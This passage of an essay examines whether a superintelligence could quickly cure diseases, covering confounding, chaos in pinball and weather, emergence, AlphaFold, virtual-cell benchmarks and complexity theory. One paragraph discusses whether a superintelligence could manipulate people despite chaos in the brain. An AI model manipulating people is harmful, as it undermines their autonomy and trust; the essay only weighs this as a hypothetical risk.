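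When many able people work separately on the same data and all stop at the same poor result, the data may not support a better one. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 research teams received nearly 13,000 facts about each of some 4,200 families and tried to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades at fifteen. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts. Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that experience also brings little improvement in fields where people seldom find out whether they were right. He cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that puts clinical psychologists and stockbrokers among the poor performers. Neither pattern is conclusive, since people may share a blind spot that a superintelligence would not have.

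Sometimes an outcome depends on a variable that nobody has recorded. Doctors gave human blood transfusions throughout the nineteenth century, and some patients recovered while others died. Around 1900 Karl Landsteiner discovered blood groups when he mixed blood samples from colleagues in Vienna and saw that some combinations clumped. A brilliant reader of the old case reports might have guessed that blood comes in incompatible types, but could not have known the next patient's type without a test that nobody had invented yet.

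Confounding, which can be hard to spot, occurs when the people who take a drug also differ in some other way that affects their health. Suppose that a pill does nothing, and that the risk of heart disease is 5% for people who live healthily and 20% for people who don't. Of 1,000 people who take the pill, 800 live healthily, so there are 40 + 40 = 80 cases. Of 1,000 people who don't take it, only 200 live healthily, so there are 10 + 160 = 170 cases. The useless pill appears to cut the risk by more than half, and a million more records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. If the records include how people lived, anyone can compare people with similar habits and see that the pill does nothing. If they don't, even a superintelligence would need another source of evidence, such as a trial that assigns the pill at random.

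Large studies of women who had chosen hormone replacement therapy suggested that it protected the heart, but in 2002 a randomised trial of about 16,600 American women found more heart disease among those who took a common form of it. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues re-analysed data from one of the older studies, following each woman from when she started treatment, and got a result close to the trial's. Part of the answer had been in the old data, although the researchers already knew what the trial had found when they re-analysed it.

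Some of the measurements an AI would need have never been made. AlphaFold could learn its task because laboratories had spent fifty years measuring the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins. Nobody has a comparable collection for the effects of new drugs in people. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-sized molecules at around 10⁶⁰, and almost none of them has ever been given to a person. If a drug already in use can cure a disease, existing records may contain the evidence. An AI might also predict the effects of a molecule that no one has made, but nobody can check that prediction until someone takes the drug.

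## Whether the system can be predicted, or only steered

Some systems cannot be predicted far ahead, even when people know their governing laws and can measure them well. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so a forecast that is almost perfect at first soon becomes useless. If a cure or a peace plan depended on such a forecast, more intelligence might not help.

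### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in a post for the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap L between any two. The ball moves at constant speed, bounces perfectly, and scores points as long as it stays among the disks.

Suppose the ball heads for a disk along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. It strikes at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ, and leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line it came in on. If the aim is off by a tiny distance db, the angle of impact changes by dθ = db/(R cos θ) and the ball's new direction changes by 2dθ. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is off by at least 2L dθ, or (2L/R) × db/cos θ. Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R.

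With disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, 2L/R is 5, so after N bounces the error has grown at least 5ᴺ-fold. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, because 5¹² is about 244 million. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the next disk may miss it.

Better aim helps little. If the aim is accurate to 0.1 mm, the error is 1.25 cm after three bounces and 6.25 cm after four, so a player can predict about three bounces. With aim accurate to the width of an atom, which is a million times better, the player could predict about twelve. Because the error grows fivefold with each bounce, each tenfold gain in precision adds only ln 10/ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces.

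Heninger calls twelve bounces the theoretical limit because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. This limit is too strict, since the principle restricts heavy objects much less than atoms. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, it allows an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would give about 22 bounces. But even precision ten million times finer than an atom would add only ten more bounces, and nobody could make disks that smooth.

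The obstacle here is incomplete knowledge of the system's starting state. Computational irreducibility is a different obstacle, because even someone who knows the starting state exactly has to compute every step to find the outcome.

### From pinball to brains

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, generalize from this example. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that nobody knows the present exactly, and that in a chaotic system, knowing the present approximately is not enough to predict the distant future even approximately. Greater intelligence must therefore bring diminishing returns wherever success depends on such forecasts. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three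 games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and machines far outplay people at chess, but in pinball neither people nor machines can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) extends the argument to people, more tentatively. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the nerve cells of the retina respond to each flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second only every other response is the same, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen the responses are chaotic. Brain recordings during an epileptic seizure are also clearly chaotic, but recordings of normal brain activity are ambiguous, because some kinds of noise look just like chaos. The paper concludes that even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in whatever respects the brain is chaotic. It suggests that a superintelligence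 might therefore find people harder to manipulate than some fear.

This argument is much less secure than the pinball calculation. Chaos in single nerve cells may average out over millions of them, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot show uncertainty passing all the way from atoms to behaviour. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the heads of twenty people over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what the person was doing, with chaotic bursts when behaviour changed. Persuasion also doesn't require predicting anyone's exact thoughts. An advertiser only needs to know that a certain message makes more people buy.

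### The weather as a test

Weather is the best-measured test of these ideas because forecasters check their predictions every day. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that detailed forecasts could never reach much beyond two weeks, however good the measurements. His limit is stricter than the one in pinball, where every tenfold gain in precision extends the prediction by the same 1.4 bounces. In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. If halving the error added two days, halving it again added one day, the next halving added half a day, and so on, no amount of precision would add more than four days.

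Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe the physical process by which a tiny error spoils a weather forecast. The error grows very fast where air rises and forms storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast clouds bear no relation to the real ones. It then spreads outwards in waves, and after about two weeks it affects even the planet's largest weather patterns.

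Forecasts have not reached this limit yet. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) puts the doubling time of errors in AI weather models at about 33 to 37 hours. At that rate, starting measurements ten times as precise would delay a given error by about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), or nearly five days. Forecasts are now useful for about ten days, so this would bring them close to Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the very fast growth of small errors takes over at around that point, after which further precision would add much less.

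AI weather models at first seemed to imply that good enough measurements could extend a forecast without limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather, a model that Huawei trained on 39 years of weather records. They started several forecasts from conditions that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement error. In a conventional simulation based on the laws of physics, the forecasts drew apart extremely fast in the first three hours. In Pangu-Weather they drew apart slowly, and after three days the energy in the differences between their winds was about 100,000 times too small.

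Selz and Craig regard this as a fault in the AI model, and later evidence supports them. In 2026 they tested six AI models, and none reproduced the growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined four models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors in these models spread to larger scales over time, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast early growth, most clearly NeuralGCM, which combines AI with conventional physics.

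The same fault may explain why AI forecasts are so good. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. The models therefore learn the average effect of those motions on large weather patterns, but not the errors they cause. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while a one-hour version showed faster, more realistic error growth but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Kelly is right that a fast simulation has to leave something out, but in this case the omission improved the forecasts.

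The most serious challenge to the two-week limit came from Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025). They ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting conditions until the two matched as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of runs the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. They argued that the atmosphere must be predictable for longer than Lorenz thought.

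But nobody can adjust the starting conditions this way without already knowing the outcome. At four days, the adjusted conditions also cut the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather, so much of the adjustment had probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then adjusted the model instead of the starting conditions. Over ten days this cut the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting conditions. If either adjustment can produce a good match, such a match does not show that anyone has found the true state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain of their earlier interpretation.

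AI has improved shorter-range forecasts. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which AI models beat the best conventional ones up to ten days ahead, and once trained, the AI models can run tens of thousands of times faster. But ten days is still within Lorenz's limit, and nobody has yet shown that a detailed forecast made in advance can stay useful much beyond two weeks.

### Acting without a detailed forecast

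In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger argues that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. Critics in the comments reject this step. One points out that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because they get tired. Heninger himself explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that brings it back to the flipper, which keeps it away from the parts of the board where its path is chaotic. We can therefore infer very little from the calculation of twelve bounces about how high a player can score.

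Many plans also need only an average. July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Vonich and Hakim note that the average of many forecasts keeps some skill for up to about 23 days. But averages can themselves change unpredictably, as Heninger and Johnson warn. For example, a life insurer can forecast how many of a million customers will die next year, unless there is a pandemic.

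Repeated correction, or feedback, can work even when small details affect the outcome. Suppose that after every bounce a camera locates Heninger's ball to within 0.1 mm and a magnet puts it back on course with the same accuracy. The error still grows fivefold before the next correction, but only to 0.5 mm, however long the game lasts. The controller never needs a prediction more than one bounce ahead. Without the magnet, the same camera's measurements could be used to predict three bounces.

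Engineers and doctors already steer some systems that they can't predict far ahead. Experimental fusion reactors use rapidly adjusted magnets to hold a hot gas that would otherwise escape almost at once. In 1992 Alan Garfinkel and colleagues used small, carefully timed electrical pulses to make the chaotic beating of a piece of rabbit heart regular. An implant approved in the United States in 2013 detects the abnormal brain activity that comes before an epileptic seizure and responds with electrical pulses, which makes seizures less frequent in many patients. Sensitivity to small pushes can also be an advantage. In the 1980s NASA sent an old spacecraft to a comet on very little fuel, because a small, well-timed push, followed by the pull of the Moon, greatly changed its path.

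According to AI Impacts, a controller using feedback must act before the errors have grown too large, and must be able to push on the same things that the errors disturb. Completely controlling a brain would take more than one correction a second, some of them at microscopic points inside it. Nobody can yet steer a hurricane, although the mathematician John von Neumann hoped in the 1950s that people would learn to control the weather. Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* add that control over a chaotic system ends once the corrections stop, and that other agents can cancel the corrections if they react faster. There can also be too little time, as when a leader has minutes to decide whether a missile warning is false.

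Chaos therefore limits what an AI can achieve only if the outcome depends on details that nobody can forecast, avoid, or correct for in time. Without these conditions, the same argument would show that people can't carry out long plans, yet people have landed on the Moon. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities a plan could use. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* they grant that engineers can often remove chaos or make it irrelevant. They also doubt Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's suggestion that people with simpler AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at long-range planning.

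### What a cancer treatment has to predict

Tumours evolve partly at random. As tumour cells divide, they make errors copying their DNA, and occasionally an error lets a cell survive a drug. No AI could forecast which cell will become resistant, but a doctor doesn't need to know that to treat the tumour.

A tumour a centimetre across can contain about a billion cells. Suppose that one cell in ten million resists drug A, and that one in ten million resists drug B for an unrelated reason. About 100 cells then resist A, so treatment with A alone will probably fail when those cells multiply. The share of cells that resist both drugs is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹⁴, so the expected number in the tumour is 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁴ = 10⁻⁵. Only about one such tumour in 100,000 would contain a cell that could survive both drugs given at once. Even in a tumour with a thousand times as many cells, the chance is only about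 one in a hundred.

These numbers are invented, and they depend on the two kinds of resistance being unrelated. If one cell in a billion has a single mutation that protects it against both drugs, the chance that the tumour contains at least one such cell is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. So the treatment requires a good estimate of how common each kind of resistance is, and of whether any mutation protects against both drugs. Researchers can get these estimates from tumour samples and laboratory tests. Drug combinations already control HIV and cure most children with leukaemia. They work less well against many other cancers, partly because the drugs can fail for the same reasons and partly because patients can tolerate only so many at once.

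Doctors can also use feedback. Robert Gatenby's group at the Moffitt Cancer Center gave men with advanced prostate cancer a drug until their blood level of PSA, a protein that roughly tracks the size of the tumour, had fallen by half. The doctors then stopped the drug until PSA returned to its starting level. During the pause, cells that the drug can kill grow back and compete with the resistant ones. In results published in 2022, the cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in 17 men treated this way, compared with 14.3 months in 16 similar men who had standard treatment. The group did not assign the men at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

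This approach aims to contain the cancer rather than cure it, so the corrections have to continue for as long as the patient lives. It suits prostate cancer because doctors can follow the tumour with a blood test for PSA, which usually changes over weeks and so gives them time to respond. Few other cancers have such a convenient test.

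## Whether a cell or a body can be computed from its parts

Even a doctor who adjusts a treatment well has to wait for the patient to respond. If a computer could work out what a drug does to a cell or a whole body, researchers could try thousands of treatments on the computer first. Physicists already know the laws that govern the atoms in a body, so computing power can seem to be the only thing missing.

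### Why knowing the laws is not enough

*More Is Different* (1972), by the physicist Philip Anderson, gave the best-known argument against this view. Anderson accepted that living bodies obey the same basic laws as everything else, but he denied that people who have those laws can start from them and "reconstruct the universe". Large collections of particles behave in new ways at each level of complexity, and it takes new research to find out how. Jogalekar relies on this idea, which is called emergence.

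Anderson starts with ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen can slip through the base of the pyramid, and it does so about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule points neither way. Phosphine, which has the same shape but twice the weight, flips a tenth as often. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flip. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and can be left-handed or right-handed. It never flips, and living things make only one of the two forms. The laws that govern these molecules are the same for left and right, so nobody could calculate from them which form life uses. A chemist has to find out by observation, though in this case a single observation is enough.

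His other main example is superconductivity, in which some very cold metals lose all electrical resistance. Physicists took thirty years to explain it after they had all the laws they needed, which shows how hard it is to get from the laws to the behaviour. But they had also seen the effect in the laboratory, so for much of that time they mainly lacked an idea. A better thinker might have needed far less time.

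In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Laughlin and Pines write out a single equation that covers air, water, rocks and people, and that agrees in minute detail with experiments on atoms and small molecules. But no computer can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles, and a single water molecule has ten electrons. If it takes N numbers to describe one particle, it takes Nᵏ to describe k of them. On a coarse grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points, N is 1,000, so ten particles take 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, numbers.

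Laughlin and Pines conclude that no computer will ever break this barrier. They think nobody could work out the rules of emergent behaviour from the equation without experiments, and they call it "patently absurd" to predict from the equation what a protein does. But the barrier applies only to accurate solutions on ordinary computers. Chemists avoid it by using approximations, the most popular of which tracks only the density of electrons at each point in space. Quantum computers may one day solve the equation exactly for some molecules. Laughlin and Pines accept that approximations explain a great deal, such as why chemical bonds have the strength they do, but warn that these methods are least reliable where there are no experiments to guide them. This is a serious problem for new drugs, which nobody has tested.

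Emergence can also make prediction easier. Laughlin and Pines point out that sound travels through crystals in the same general way whatever the atoms are, and that a few measured numbers, such as stiffness, are enough to describe it. Doctors use similar regularities. For many drugs, the amount in the blood halves in a fixed time. If that time is six hours, a sixteenth of the dose is left after a day. Knowing the halving time lets a doctor plan the next dose without knowing which enzymes break the drug down.

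### Computational irreducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram gives a more general reason why some systems are hard to predict. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome without working through every step.

His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. Suppose that a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black a step earlier, and that the first row has a single black cell. The pattern soon looks complicated, but whenever the number of steps is a power of two, exactly two cells are black, and they are that many places to the left and right of the start. This shortcut gives the row after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps without computing the rows before it. In Wolfram's rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour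 were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. This rule is hardly more complicated, yet much of the pattern it produces looks random, and Wolfram found that pattern only by running the rule.

To see whether AI could find shortcuts that people miss, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of one such system. The network was given the top half of each pattern and had to continue it. It got the simple parts right, but usually got the complicated parts only vaguely right. The network was tiny by today's standards, so its performance is weak evidence of what a larger one could do. A modern AI agent would probably write a program that runs the rule and gets every cell right, but the program would still have to compute every step.

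Wolfram concludes that AI will never solve all of science. But he also holds that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, features that can be predicted with little effort, and that AI may be good at finding them. Whether a disease is curable depends on whether the features that matter to patients lie in such pockets, which his argument does not establish. An irreducible process can also be fast to compute. A computer can run rule 30 far faster than a person with a pencil, and medicine would need a computer to simulate a cell faster than the real cell operates.

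Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that nobody can model complex systems, including the brain and the rest of a living body, well enough to make the predictions that technology needs. They use this to argue against human-level AI, which they think would require such a model of the brain. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they have shown this only for existing mathematics and have not ruled out that another kind could work. He adds that a model can be useful without being perfect. A self-driving car, for example, only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

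Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never demanded perfection. In their view, mathematics can capture only regularities, and living systems are too irregular for it. But the atmosphere is also a complex system by their criteria, and forecasters make useful predictions about it up to ten days ahead. People can therefore model some complex systems well enough for some purposes, and researchers have to find out case by case whether they can do so for a given disease.

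### The cost of simulating every atom

The most direct way to compute a protein from its parts is molecular dynamics, in which a program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Some bonds between atoms vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so each step must cover less time than that, typically two femtoseconds. Simulating one millisecond, in which a small protein can fold or change shape, then takes 10⁻³ / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps.

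In 2010 David Shaw's group in New York published the first simulation to cover a millisecond of a protein's motion. The protein had only 58 amino acids, the units that make up proteins, yet the group had to build a special supercomputer to simulate it. A year later the group simulated twelve small proteins folding by themselves into shapes close to the measured ones, so the method works at least for small proteins that fold fast.

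A human cell growing in a dish takes about a day to divide, and simulating that day would take 4.3 × 10¹⁹ steps. The fastest special-purpose machines need roughly a microsecond per step, even for a small protein. At that speed, simulating the day would take 1.4 million years. Adding more machines would not help much, because each step starts from the positions the previous step produced. A human cell also has around 10¹⁴ atoms, about five billion times as many as Shaw's protein and the water around it.

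Kelly's point that a simulation runs faster than its subject only by leaving something out is therefore correct for atoms and cells, by an enormous margin. But researchers rarely need every atom. A 2022 essay by Markov Bio describes a model of a bacterium with just 493 genes. The model follows the cell through a whole cycle of growth, mostly by tracking how many molecules of each kind the cell contains and how fast they react. Leaving out the atoms saves computing but makes the model depend more on measurements. Its builders needed measured reaction rates, and a human cell has about 20,000 genes for proteins alone.

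### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best example of a shortcut. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can refold by itself in a test tube, so the order of the amino acids must be enough to fix the shape. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, and trying ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Proteins often fold in less than a second, so they clearly do not try every shape, and a predictor might not have to either.

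Meanwhile, laboratories measured protein shapes one at a time, mostly by growing crystals of a protein and firing X-rays at them, which could take years. They shared the results in the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven structures. Every two years from 1994, teams also competed to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a measurement. For many years the best entries on the harder proteins scored around 40 or lower.

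Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the contest in 2018 but fell well short of experimental accuracy. In 2020 a redesigned version reached a median score of 92.4. It had learned from about 170,000 measured structures and from huge databases of protein sequences from many species. The sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. A change in one often has to make up for a change in the other. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that had been catalogued. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

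Optimists can fairly point out that AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours without simulating billions of steps of folding, and without a complete theory of how proteins fold. Sceptics had used predicting protein shapes as an example of what computers cannot do.

But sceptics can fairly say that the experiments came first. The 170,000 structures cost about $17 billion, at a common rough estimate of $100,000 each, and no amount of thinking in 1971 could have replaced them. AlphaFold also didn't derive anything from the equation that Laughlin and Pines wrote down, so their claim about that equation still stands. Its predictions cover only part of what doctors need to know. It gives the final shape of a protein, but is much less reliable about how a single mutation changes that shape, and large parts of many human proteins have no fixed shape. Doctors also can't tell from a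 protein's shape whether blocking it will help a patient.

Predicting protein structure, the problem AlphaFold worked on, had three advantages that few other problems in biology share. Most proteins have one fairly definite structure, laboratories around the world had recorded known structures in the same format, and a prediction contest made it obvious when a method worked.

### Attempts to predict whole cells

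Several groups are trying to do for cells what AlphaFold did for proteins by building a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a changed gene or a drug. To train and test such models, researchers change the activity of one gene at a time in thousands of living cells and measure how active every other gene becomes by counting its RNA copies.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with some deliberately crude rules. Five of the models had first learned from data on millions of cells. The main test used data from leukaemia cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other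 half.

One of the crude rules assumes that the effects of two genes combine. If gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B triples it, the rule predicts that both together will raise it sixfold. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models made larger errors. The researchers also found that a pair had a surprising effect in 5,035 of 124,000 possible cases, or about 4%. No model was better at finding these cases than a rule that predicts no change. On genes missing from the training data, no model consistently beat a rule that always predicts the average response.

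A large contest the same year gave a similar result. For its first Virtual Cell Challenge, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, measured about 300,000 embryonic stem cells after turning down 300 genes, and asked teams to predict the results for genes it had held back. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. According to the Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all the models had a higher average error across all genes than a simple baseline. They did better at telling the effects of different genes apart and at picking out which genes had changed, but one team showed that exaggerating every prediction raised the score for telling effects apart. The winning team added ordinary statistics to its neural network after finding that AI alone did not reliably beat statistical methods. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025)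 describes how a statistical method from 1970 led the contest for a while and finished fifteenth.

How accurate a model appears depends heavily on how it is scored. Suppose a drug changes 100 of a cell's 10,000 active genes. A model that predicts no change is right about 99% of the genes but has learned nothing about the drug. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures and found this problem throughout the field. For most datasets, the predicted and measured activity of all genes had a correlation above 0.95, mainly because most genes barely changed. PerturbNet was clearly the best at listing the genes that changed most after an untried change to a single gene, and its lists overlapped with the measured ones by 56% on average. Most other methods failed at this on several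 datasets. No method could reliably apply what it had learned from one type of cell to another.

The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that newer comparisons have found measures on which the large models do better, and describes the question as unsettled. PerturbNet's result supports this. But medicine most needs the ability to transfer knowledge between cell types, because researchers can't do these experiments on the brain cells of a living patient. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) tested only this ability. Teams had to predict the effect of turning down genes in six cell lines, having seen those cells only in their normal state. When it announced the contest, the institute wrote that it would be "pleasantly surprised" if anyone matched AlphaFold's success that year.

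One likely reason for the poor results is a shortage of data. With 20,000 genes there are about 200 million pairs, and the main test measured 124 of them, in one type of cell. Reading a cell's RNA also destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a change. The data are growing fast, and one collection now covers 379 drug treatments and 100 million cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that data on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little, whereas data from gene-changing experiments in a different cell line helped a simple model beat all the others.

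A fairly poor model can still be useful. If 20 of 20,000 genes would make good drug targets for some disease, a laboratory that tests genes at random will find one target per 1,000 tests on average. If a model can narrow the search to 1,000 genes that include ten of the targets, the laboratory will find one per 100 tests, though it will miss the other ten.

### Problems that are hard in theory

Some sceptics appeal to computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities (the travelling salesman problem), every known method guaranteed to work needs vastly more time as the problem grows. The writer Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems, including protein folding, are like this, so even a far more intelligent machine would soon get stuck.

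Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity theory mostly concerns finding exact answers in the worst case, while real users seldom face the worst case or need an exact answer. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, even though the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Theorists have proved that simplified versions of protein folding are also hard in the worst case, but a protein that took a billion years to fold would be useless to an organism, so evolution has left mostly proteins that fold easily.

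An engineer can also avoid hard cases by choosing designs that are easy to predict. This works for designing new proteins, but doctors can't choose their patients this way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that limits of this kind would probably apply to human brains as much as to machines. These limits give no reason to think that machines will stop improving near the human level.

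Gwern also mentions that the conjectures behind some of these limits could be false, but considers this the least important way around the limits in practice. No one has proved or disproved the best known conjecture, that P does not equal NP. If it is true, a computer cannot quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

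Even a much better method might not make such problems easy. In the puzzle 3-SAT, someone must set n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Suppose a better method cut the worst-case time for 10,000 switches from 2 to the power n/10, about 10³⁰¹ steps, to 2 to the power √n, about 10³⁰ steps. These formulas are invented for illustration. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years.

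Better methods for such problems would also do little to speed up the simulation of a cell. The work in molecular dynamics grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms and the number of steps, so theorists would class it as easy. Simulating a cell this way is out of reach only because both numbers are so large. The travelling salesman problem, by contrast, is hard in theory, but people solve huge examples of it. A problem's complexity class is therefore a poor guide to whether a computer can predict a particular disease. The size of the calculation and the accuracy needed are better guides.

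### Prediction without understanding

AlphaFold predicts protein shapes well without providing a theory of folding, which suggests that medicine might not need theories either. Markov Bio's essay takes this view. It argues that biologists have spent decades drawing ever more detailed maps of how molecules interact, with disappointing results for patients, because such maps don't give doctors the control they need. It proposes training one very large neural network on every kind of biological data and using it to find which treatment turns a sick body into a healthy one.

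The essay's main evidence comes from the history of AI. In language, chess and Go, general methods that learned from large amounts of data overtook programs built on hand-coded expert knowledge. The errors of large networks also tend to fall predictably as data and computing increase. The essay predicts the same in biology, and adds that a network can pick up patterns too complicated for any person to follow.

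The essay also gives the best objection to its own proposal, which is that data on people are scarce. Researchers are not allowed to run millions of risky experiments on patients, so most of the data must come from mice and cells in dishes. The essay estimates how much more data this would require, using a formula from research on language models. If knowledge carries over from mice to people with a coefficient of 0.66, matching a million (10^6) human data points takes about a billion from mice, because the exponent rises from 6 to 6/0.66, or about 9. At a coefficient of 0.5, it takes a trillion. Nobody has measured the coefficient and, as the essay notes, the formula may not apply here. If it is even roughly right, making experiments somewhat more realistic would help more than running a huge number of extra ones.

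The virtual cell results are the closest thing to a test of this proposal, and so far they count somewhat against it. Large networks trained on messy data did worse than simple rules, and the best contest entry combined a network with hand-picked statistics. These results do not refute the essay, which predicted that smaller models with expert knowledge built in would do better at first. A fairer test will come as gene-changing experiments produce more data. The essay is wrong if the models' errors stop falling before the models become useful.

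Doctors can use drugs without understanding how they work, as they do with anaesthetics, but one of the essay's own examples of success, Gleevec, came from understanding the disease it treats, chronic myeloid leukaemia. Researchers traced this cancer to a single abnormal protein that makes blood cells keep dividing, then looked for a molecule that would block it. The essay's claim that Gleevec cured the disease is a little too strong, since most patients have to keep taking such a drug, but many now live about as long as other people.

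Understanding is most valuable in situations unlike any in the existing data. Wolfram shows this with a small network trained on part of a smooth wave. The network reproduced that part but failed almost immediately beyond it, while anyone who knew that the curve came from a weight on a spring could have continued it indefinitely. Anderson gives the example of Brian Josephson, who as a student in 1962 used the new theory of superconductivity to predict that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin barrier, with no voltage to drive it. Experimenters confirmed this within a year or so. Anderson doubts that Josephson would have found the effect without understanding the theory.

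Like Josephson's current, the effects of a drug that works in a completely new way have to be predicted without earlier examples, because no patient has taken anything similar. A network trained on older drugs might still predict those effects correctly, but only if it has learned regularities that also hold for the new drug.

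## How many laboratory experiments are needed, and how fast they can run

When researchers can't predict what a new drug will do, they have to test it, first in cells and animals and then in people. They can shorten the laboratory stage by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once, making each one faster, or measuring more in each.

In a hypothetical case, finding a promising drug takes 400 experiments of three weeks each. A team that runs them one after another needs 1,200 weeks, or about 23 years. With 100 teams, the work takes four rounds, or 12 weeks, as long as the experiments in a round don't depend on one another. If every experiment depends on the result of the one before, the extra teams save no time. Choosing experiments well enough to need only 200 would halve the time in both cases.

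### The optimists' case

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) grants, under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would often be waiting for results. But it argues that they would work to shorten the wait. They could look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, or replace one slow test with many quick ones. They could design a single bacterium that makes every drug they want to try, so that a laboratory has to build only one thing. They could also combine several tests in one and separate the results afterwards.

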